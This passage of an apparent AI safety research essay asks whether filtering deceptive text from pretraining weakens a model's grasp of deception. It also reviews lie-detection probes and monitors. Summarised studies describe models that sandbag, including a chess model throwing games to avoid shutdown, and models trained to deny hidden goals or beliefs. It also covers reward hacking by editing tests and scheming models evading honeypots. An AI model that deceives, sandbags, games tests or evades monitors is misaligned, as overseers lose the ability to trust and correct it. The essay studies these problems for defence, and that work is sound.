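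The smaller changes in the table could be noise, because the unfiltered C4 model scored 91.2 on one identification test here and 93.1 on the same test in another set of results. Still, identification got worse with every stricter threshold, both on C4 and on a second corpus, the Pile, where the strictest filter lowered identification scores by 2.7%.

A shortage of text doesn't explain the loss, even though the strictest filter removed 39% of the data. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed 54% of C4 for low quality, identification improved by 1.8%.

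Books were the most toxic part of the Pile but also included some of its best writing. Removing them, about 7% of the data, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%. A careless deception filter would remove many of the same books, because novels often have characters who lie.

The researchers advise developers to prioritize the model's ability to identify toxic content during pretraining and to reduce toxic output later. That advice is sensible for an ordinary assistant but less useful for a reference model, because the KL penalty preserves the reference model's own output. Developers therefore have to make any correction after pretraining but before they freeze the model.

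### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed that advice fully in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models, using the open Olmo design, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, whose share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so no model did worse for lack of it, and trained each version twice.

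As the 4chan share rose, the models got steadily better at identifying whether a statement was toxic. This is also evidence about recognising toxicity in what others write, but here the models had four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

The researchers also trained probes to detect whether the text a model had just processed was toxic. Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. With 25% 4chan data, the probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none. The improvement was more noticeable among the heads with the most accurate probes, and those heads matter most for the method described below. These probes detect toxicity in text someone else wrote, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a probe could detect a model's own lies.

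### Entanglement

Li and colleagues explain the improvement through entanglement. A model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i)·v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction for feature i, scaled to length one, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The measure is 0 when a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies on the same line as another. It ignores the sign because opposite directions, such as "toxic" and "polite", are as closely related as identical ones.

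Suppose three features share a two-dimensional space. If their lines are 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two of the lines are only 10 degrees apart and the third is 85 degrees from each, the third has an entanglement of 0.09 and the other two have 0.98. A model can therefore separate one feature almost completely from the others, but the others become more entangled with each other.

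When the directions for two features overlap, changing one feature also changes the other. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal writing, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informality, so the model becomes more formal as well as more polite.

To see what determines entanglement, the researchers built a toy version. They generated sequences from three Markov chains, simple processes in which each symbol determines the chances of the next. All three cycled through the same four symbols in different orders. That gave 12 features, one for each combination of chain and symbol, and the researchers trained small transformers with only four dimensions to hold them. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

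√((N − M) / ((N − 1)·M))

which is 0.43 here. They made one chain rare in the training data and then gradually added more of it, training ten models on each mixture. The rare chain's features started out more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8 as the chain became more common.

By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for something else. This is plausible, but the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy models. In the 1-billion-parameter models they measured probe accuracy, which could rise for reasons other than reduced entanglement.

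### Worse before correction, better after it

The researchers next used activation steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. They selected the 30 heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity at three strengths. Toxicity in the table runs from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better throughout.

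| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, second test | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

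The model in the last row has the lowest toxicity, but it is considerably worse at ordinary prediction. The fairest comparisons are between rows with similar losses. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data scored 16.3 on ToxiGen, while the model trained on clean data scored 36.3. The 4chan model was also less toxic than two models trained on text tagged for toxicity, which scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen and about 30 on the second test.

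Toxicity after steering was lowest with a 10% share of 4chan data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the clean model. The best share would probably differ for a larger model or another corpus.

The benefit also depended on the correction method. After DPO, which Tice and colleagues also used, ToxiGen toxicity was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was much smaller, at 39.3 versus 37.6. A similar effect may explain why Tice and colleagues' model with early exposure to stories of misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than their unfiltered model.

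Without correction, the 10% model was clearly more toxic than the clean one. If deception works the same way, a base model trained on many lies would be a worse reference than one trained on filtered data until developers corrected it, and possibly a better one afterwards.

### Removing a subject instead of a behaviour

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a model could know very little about a subject and still learn to respond to questions about it the way its developers wanted. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medicine removed, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Most filters delete whole documents, but theirs removed individual tokens, so an article about farming could lose a sentence on food poisoning and keep the rest.

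One version of the filtering, called removal, replaced each medical token with a blank marker. The other, called loss masking, let the model read medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. Removal was very effective. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal.

The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. A model trained on a corpus with whole medical documents filtered out refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

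Probes could also separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as models grew. To explain why filtering hurt recognition of toxicity but not of medicine, Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can recognize medical words just because they are unfamiliar. Toxic remarks mostly use words that also appear in the harmless training text, so unfamiliarity doesn't help identify them.

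A further test supports this. Probes were worse at separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease when applied to the filtered models than to the unfiltered one. With the filtered models, they could still identify medical text but had trouble distinguishing which kind of medicine it was about.

On this explanation, deception is a hard case for filtering. A lie such as "It has never been in a crash" contains no unfamiliar words, and honest sellers write the same sentence every day. The two researchers expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character and its ability to scheme. They may be right about technical vocabulary related to scheming, but the broader expectation doesn't fit well with their explanation of why toxicity is different.

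Loss masking could still be useful for deceptive text in the training data. In a story about a con man, a developer could mask the loss on his sales pitch and train on the rest. The pitch would stay in the model's context, but the model would not be trained to produce it, and it would still be trained on the page where the victim discovers the con. This would need a classifier that can identify the lies, which is probably easier in stories because a story, unlike most web pages, often reveals later which lines were lies.

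### Supplying the missing knowledge later

A model can also use knowledge that its training data lacked if the prompt includes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

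This is a weakness for security. In an autumn post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) warns that attackers can provide the missing knowledge in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and worries that the paper made filtering look too good. But the same weakness is useful for detecting deception, because a developer could give a filtered model a description of current scams and ask it to check an email against them.

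That is harder than the test in the paper, where the abstract contained the answer. A guide to scams won't cover the particular email in question. Someone also has to realise that the guide is needed, and the people most at risk are those who don't suspect a scam.

Later training might fill the gap, but perhaps slowly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still lacked some of the knowledge that the unfiltered model had. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted the effect of filtering to last, but it would be a problem for a developer who had accidentally filtered out the literature on fraud.

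In the same paper, the researchers used fine-tuning to try to corrupt the filtered models of Maini and colleagues, who had removed harmful text in general. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but can't reliably remove propensities that don't require it, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

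If they are right, a filter might leave a model's tendency to lie largely intact while removing the knowledge it needs to protect someone else from being cheated. Lying to please a customer is a propensity that requires no special knowledge, but recognizing a particular fraud takes precise knowledge of how it works.

### Is deception like toxicity?

The toxicity experiments are a good guide only if models learn to recognise lies the way they learn to recognise insults. They probably don't in one important respect, because insults are usually visible in the wording, while whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude from it.

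*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) gives evidence that the wording of a lie may reveal very little. It tested detectors on arguments labelled by whether their writers believed what they argued, which separates lying from being wrong. Many detectors that had done well on other datasets performed near chance. Verbal signs that researchers commonly associate with lying had no significant relation to the labels, and larger language models were no less biased in their judgements. The paper attributes the earlier successes mostly to quirks of particular datasets.

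If a model can learn little from the wording of such lies, it loses little by not reading them. It has to recognise them by working out what the speaker knew and wanted, which it can learn to do from honest text. Histories, court reports and stories about surprise parties all describe people who believe different things, keep secrets and get found out. This is the main reason to expect that a model trained on filtered data will still learn the concept of deception.

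A model may also learn little about recognizing deception from deceptive text alone, because a fake review, unlike a rude comment, doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. That information usually comes from another source, such as a newspaper article exposing the company that sells the reviews. The article may help a model recognize fake reviews more than many of the reviews themselves would. A filter that removed only lies might therefore do less harm than one that also removed honest writing about lies, which is the mistake a deception classifier is most likely to make.

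Some tricks are hard to work out from general knowledge, though. In one common fraud, a buyer sends a cheque for too much money and asks the seller to return the difference. The money appears in the seller's account, but days later the cheque bounces and the seller has to repay the bank. A model that has read about this fraud only has to remember it, while one that hasn't could still work it out if it knew that banks often release money before a cheque has cleared and thought of that at the right moment.

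The analogy with toxicity also holds better for the lies that a filter can find, which are mostly those in a recognisable style, such as phishing emails. Removing them takes away examples from which a model could have learned to recognise lies by their wording. I expect a filtered model to lose the most detection ability on familiar scams and the least on lies that require thinking about someone's motives.

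Tagging avoids much of this problem, because a tagged model trains on both kinds of text and contains a classifier for telling them apart.

The same reasoning applies to anticipating a deceptive opponent. A model that can reason about incentives can predict that a seller may hide a crash, even if it has never read a dishonest advertisement. But if a filter removes most dishonest advertisements, sellers will appear more honest in the remaining corpus than they are, and a model trained on it could underestimate how often people lie. No experiment here tests this, but the risk seems real because text prediction trains a model to match how often things occur in its data.

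### Would a probe still be able to read the model's own lies?

Filtering could make a model's lies harder to detect from its activations, because separating true statements from false ones would help it less in predicting text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that a model can learn this separation. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which statements that appeared together were either all true or all false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line in its activations, which helped it predict that false text would continue with another false statement. The researchers found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

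If every falsehood in a corpus were a lie, a perfect filter for deception would remove all the false statements, and learning to tell true from false would no longer improve the model's predictions. A less effective filter would reduce the benefit. Suppose each document is either wholly true or wholly false, and the model has already learned the facts. If 1% of documents are false, recognizing which kind it is reading lowers the model's prediction loss by an average of 0.081 bits per yes-or-no statement. If a filter cuts the false share to 0.1%, as the hypothetical filter in the second section did for deceptive documents, the reduction falls to 0.011 bits, about a seventh as much.

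A good deception filter would leave honest mistakes, old science and fiction in a real corpus, and false statements cluster in those too. The incentive would therefore shrink by less than this calculation suggests, but nobody knows how much less, or how small it can get before the direction stops forming.

Some probes are trained to detect intent instead of truth. The default method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a model the same statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person, then trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. The paper tests such probes on ten datasets with several kinds of deception and finds that they respond to intent, not to the subject of the statement.

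The two instructions differ in a single word, so the method works only if the model represents that word's meaning. A model with a weak concept of deception would give the probe a weak signal. The third ability in the table therefore depends partly on the first.

Filtering could also make lies harder to detect if the model learns to lie later. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a shopping assistant for claiming that products have features they lack, as in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. A model that had read a great deal about fraud might represent these claims in the same way as other lies, so a probe trained on other lies would catch them. A filtered model might represent them as good service, and such a probe could miss them. This is speculation, but it would be fairly easy to test.

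### Writing about misaligned AI

The case against filtering is stronger for writing about AI systems that deceive people. Much of this writing is honest analysis, and a model trained without it will learn less about the risks of AI. It will be less useful to AI safety researchers, and it may give bad advice to a legislator who asks what could go wrong. Tice and colleagues' filtered model seemed to have a poor grasp even of what an AI system is.

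Rathi and Radford mention that developers might remove text about honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and about how people monitor a model's reasoning, so that a scheming model would know less about how to avoid getting caught. But a model that helps to design honeypots or reads other models' reasoning needs the same information. A developer who wants both kinds of model would have to train them on different data or decide which use matters more.

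Ignorance of deception could also cause problems in later training. Suppose a model discovers during reinforcement learning that it can pass a coding test by editing the test. If it has read about this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, it may recognise it as a known fault in the training setup. Filtering out all discussion of reward hacking might make the model less likely to try it. But if the model found the trick anyway and was rewarded, it would have less context for interpreting the reward, and might conclude that its developers approve of cheating in general.

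At present, a model that has learned one bad habit sometimes starts talking like a film villain, which is alarming but easy to notice. A model that had never read about villainous machines might pick up the same habit without showing this warning sign. Whether that would happen is unknown, and few people would keep a model's worst tendencies just to make bad habits easier to detect.

These drawbacks are harder to accept because filtering isn't the only way to get a well-behaved model. The documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added worked better than their filter, and could teach a model about the danger as well as the good behaviour.

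### A direct test

No published study appears to have removed deceptive text from pretraining and then measured any of the four abilities. Li and colleagues list dishonest content among the things developers usually try to exclude, but they test only toxicity and leave other features to future work.

The four models proposed earlier for measuring honesty would serve here too, but each ability needs its own measurement.

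To test whether a model understands the concept of deception, researchers could give it short stories in which someone says something false and ask whether the statement was a lie, a mistake or a joke. The stories should be new, because a model can answer questions about famous ones from memory.

The most informative test of recognition would use frauds that first appeared after the training data ended. The unfiltered model has an advantage on older frauds because it has read about them. If it also did better on new ones, reading about deception would have taught it something general. Researchers should test the models both before and after a little fine-tuning, because a gap that disappears after a thousand labelled examples is a much smaller problem than one that remains.

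Testing the probes would require models that lie. Researchers could reward each model for the same false claims, train a probe on each model using half of the situations, and compare the probes' AUROC on the other half. They would have to check that each model knew the truth, since otherwise the filtered model might only seem to lie less.

Anticipation is the hardest to measure, because a model that trusts nobody will never be fooled. One test could be a bargaining game in which half of each model's opponents are honest and half are dishonest. A good negotiator would ask for proof when the other side had a reason to lie and still reach agreements with the honest half.

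## Can a separate lie detector supply what filtering removes?

A separate lie detector can supply part of what filtering removes. Current detectors are good at catching lies like the ones they were trained on, and large models are good at spotting lies when the rest of the conversation reveals them. Unfamiliar kinds of lie are much harder to detect. Nobody appears to have built a detector for a model trained on data without deceptive text.

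The proposal is to train one model on filtered text, freeze it as the honest reference, and use a separate system to detect lies. That system can learn from the scams and fake reviews that the reference never saw. It could be a second language model that reads transcripts, or a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained. The reference would then only have to be honest, and its ignorance of fraud would matter less.

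A second model can use only the text it is given. If two assistants both say "I have no hidden goal" and only one of them is lying, no reader can tell which. A probe might be able to, but developers normally have to train it on the model it reads.

### Training on pairs

Probes usually learn from pairs of honest and dishonest examples. In the method described in the previous section, a model processes the same statement, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale", after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one. The probe turns the activations into a probability:

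P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until P(lie) is close to 1 after the dishonest instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. Unlike CCS, this method needs a label for every example.

The instruction provides that label without extra work, but the label may describe the wrong thing. Jayabahu found that probes could separate honest from deceptive instructions even when the reply stated no answer. A high score may therefore mean only that the probe detects which instruction the model was given.

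Other detectors learn from complete answers. Each of the 65,000 examples in the DolusChat dataset gives an AI system a sensitive fact and a question, and pairs a truthful reply with one that hides the fact. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

Training a separate lie detector brings back the deceptive examples and honesty labels that the reference was meant to do without. The examples don't make the reference less honest, because training a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the system as a whole is no longer label-free.

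### Unfamiliar lies

The Anthropic study by Hopkins and colleagues shows that the labels are hard to get right and that detectors can learn narrowly from them. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model reads that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, then chooses a bad move and stands by it. In another, the model picks a wrong multiple-choice answer that is marked with a star and invents a reason that doesn't mention the star. About a quarter of the labels changed on review, as noted in the first section.

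The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning, on kinds of lie it had trained on | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning, on other kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, simply asked | 0.98–0.99 |

Training on a wider mix of lies didn't close the gap. Detectors trained on other lies were nearly useless at detecting sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), although training on one false claim of inability helped them detect the chess lies. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like.

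The star example suggests another explanation. When the model writes its reason, it may be unable to detect that the star determined its choice. It would then be making up a plausible story without hiding anything, and training on labels couldn't teach it to report a cause it can't detect.

The Qwen result supports using a second language model as the detector, since a large model did very well without special training. Models of all sizes also did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. But some of these lies were easy to catch because the transcript included an instruction to lie.

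*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found a similar problem with probes. On ten datasets, a probe trained with the usual pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on Gemma 2 9B, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, such as one trained on instructions about lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score, whereas a developer would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

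### Using a detector during training

A detector could also help to keep the trained model honest. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their probe checks the answers that will train a reward model. Answers it flags go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one who tends to prefer a good lie to the truth. The simulated labellers give a truthful answer a score of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. They therefore prefer an unflagged lie to a truthful answer about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

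The formula from the first section shows why a detector and an honest reference could work well together. Suppose those scores are the rewards, β is 0.25, and the detector always misses the same tenth of the reference's lies. After training, the model would be honest this often:

| Reference honest | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 95% |

Training punishes lies the detector catches and rewards those it misses, so nearly all the remaining lies are undetected. A more honest reference model helps by giving training fewer undetected lies to amplify.

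In the real experiments, the researchers measured undetected deception, the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive and got past the detector. With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, this share fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. It could still be as high as 14% because the 99% catch rate applies to ready-made lies in a dataset, not to the new answers that the model wrote itself.

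Better detection is only part of the reason for the improvement. Before this training, the smallest models deceived about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. The researchers also ran the 405-billion-parameter model only once.

Their analysis includes some of the most direct evidence that the reference matters. Across 14 groups of experiments, they compared two predictors of the final model's undetected deception: the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the reference model's own rate of undetected deception. Both were positively associated with the outcome in every group. Their effects did not differ significantly in 12 groups, and the reward model's preference had a clearly larger effect in the other two. This evidence is correlational, and the references differed in size and fine-tuning, so it does not test the effect of filtering deception out of pretraining data.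 But it fits the theory that a more honest reference leads to a more honest final model.

The method gets expensive when the detector's training data don't match the task. According to FAR.AI's summary of the study, when detectors were set to catch 90% of lies, one trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers on that dataset. Detectors trained on MASK wrongly flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen, so the expensive labeller would have to check about half of Qwen's honest answers.

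### Lies that nobody asked for

Most detectors learn from lies the model was told to tell, but the lies that matter in practice are mostly spontaneous. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested the two kinds separately, measuring how often a detector scored a deceptive reply higher than the truthful reply to the same question. Guessing would achieve 50%. The detector achieved 90% to 100% on instructed lies. On spontaneous lies it achieved 53% to 72%, depending on the model and the training data. At its normal setting, it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

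The researchers don't think this proves that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle and some were hardly lies. Poor performance on such cases may be due as much to the labels as to the detector. In one example, an AI reports on food deliveries to a refugee shelter, which contained only 60% of the promised supplies. The "deceptive" reply admits that 40% was missing, but also claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments. In another, both replies disclose the same security failure in almost the same words, and the detector gives them nearly identical scores.

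A smaller study had better results with lies that were probably clearer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and compared its lies with instructed ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers:

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
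|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous lies | 98% | 93% |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed lies almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed lies did less well on spontaneous ones. The activation directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so they overlap only partly. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote. If the pattern holds, spontaneous lies are the most useful examples for training a probe, but an honest reference model produces very few of them.

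### Models with something to hide

Testing a lie detector on a hidden belief requires a model that holds that belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that many earlier tests may not have met this requirement. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial, or may be repeating a learned response. In both cases the model isn't lying, so a detector is right not to flag the denial.

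The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models that denied a belief in their answers but revealed it in their written reasoning. One model believes its user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but when the user asks directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers tested some of the models on tasks unlike their training, where the gender models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time.

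They tested four detectors on these models and on ordinary models with instructions to lie. The figures are median balanced accuracies, and the first column covers the ordinary versions of the same models:

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 85% | 52% |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
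| Language model that reads the written reasoning | not reported | 82% |

The three detectors that didn't read the reasoning lost most of their ability, and two performed close to chance. The 82% figure is partly circular, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Across 31 models, all four detectors were better at detecting instructed lies when the model being tested was more capable. It is unknown whether the same is true of trained lies.

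Models that censor political topics are a more natural test because their developers trained them for commercial use, not for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge they were withholding.

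The censored models were good at detecting their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's, the censored model classified it almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. Asking a model directly about its own answer was less reliable, and the smaller model produced confessions more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated facts, such as the one about the blue whale, did nearly as well as the classification method on the smaller model but worse on the larger one.

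*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the winner of one track of a public lie-detection competition, in which entrants could inspect the models' activations, also used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. This complicates the division of labour, because the model in training starts as a copy of the reference. If filtering has weakened the reference's ability to recognise lies, it has also weakened one of the best detectors. The censored models don't show that this detector would still work after filtering, because their developers suppressed what the models say, whereas filtering removes text the model could have learned from.

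### Too few lies to learn from

The more honest a reference model is, the worse the data for training a probe on its own lies. Suppose a checker catches every lie in a million answers but also labels 1% of the honest answers as lies. If the model lies 20% of the time, the checker flags 200,000 lies and 8,000 honest answers, so 96% of the flagged answers are lies. If the model lies 0.1% of the time, the checker flags 1,000 lies and 9,990 honest answers, so only 9% of the flagged answers are lies.

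This has already happened on a small scale. Cooney and colleagues had to drop a fourteenth model from their tests because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data.

Developers could tell the reference to lie, but a filtered model might do it badly, and instructed lies may be a poor substitute for spontaneous ones. They could train a copy to lie, but would then have to show that the copy still believes the truth. Or they could record the reference's activations as it processes lies written by other models or people.

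The last option has the best evidence so far. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a set of 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the conversation itself shows whether the final statement is false. For example, an assistant answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate. Most of the models they studied had written none of these transcripts, and no model had written more than 3%. The researchers trained a new probe for each model using the same transcripts.

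These probes also worked on lies that the conversation doesn't reveal. On censored topics, their AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROC was above 0.9 for five, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one that does badly at mathematics on purpose. These results are much better than those of the earlier probes, so a probe doesn't always need lies from the model it reads.

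A simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe. These results may therefore depend less on the large dataset, and more on the choice of question and model, than it first appears.

One of the eight models shows a limit of the probe that more data may not remove. The model promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so, but it behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that with free users the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe is right in both cases, but someone who tested only the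 free version would miss the problem.

All the models in these experiments were pretrained on ordinary data, which contains plenty of deception. Running the same transcripts through a filtered and an unfiltered model would be a fairly easy way to test whether filtering weakens the signal that a probe detects.

### Moving a detector between models

A probe's weights can't be copied directly to an unrelated model, because the same position in the list of activations means something different there. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) gets around this with relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to the activations for a shared set of examples. A probe trained on one model family then detected lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.933, or 0.821 when the method of getting the model to lie also changed. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the models were small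 and the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. In the main tests, the lies came from role-play prompts and the honest answers came from short, direct questions.

Another approach is to run the suspect model's transcript through a second model and probe the second model's activations. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't. The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activations. The AUROC was 0.979, but the detector caught only 57% of deceptive runs when it wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, and 19% when it wrongly flagged 1%. At the 2% setting, 10,000 runs that included 100 deceptive ones would produce 57 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

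This approach avoids the honest reference's problem, because developers can train the reading model on as much deception as they like. But the reading model sees only the transcript, so it can't catch a false denial when the same words would be honest coming from another model.

A lie detector built on a reference model would be most useful if it also worked on the answers of the model trained from it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues scored the trained model's answers by running them through the original model and applying a probe to the original's activations. When they retrained the probe on the trained model's activations, the measured rate of undetected deception hardly changed. A developer might therefore be able to build a probe once, on the reference model, and keep using it during later training. In this experiment, though, the KL penalty kept the two models close, and the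 trained model was always hiding a fact that appeared in the conversation.
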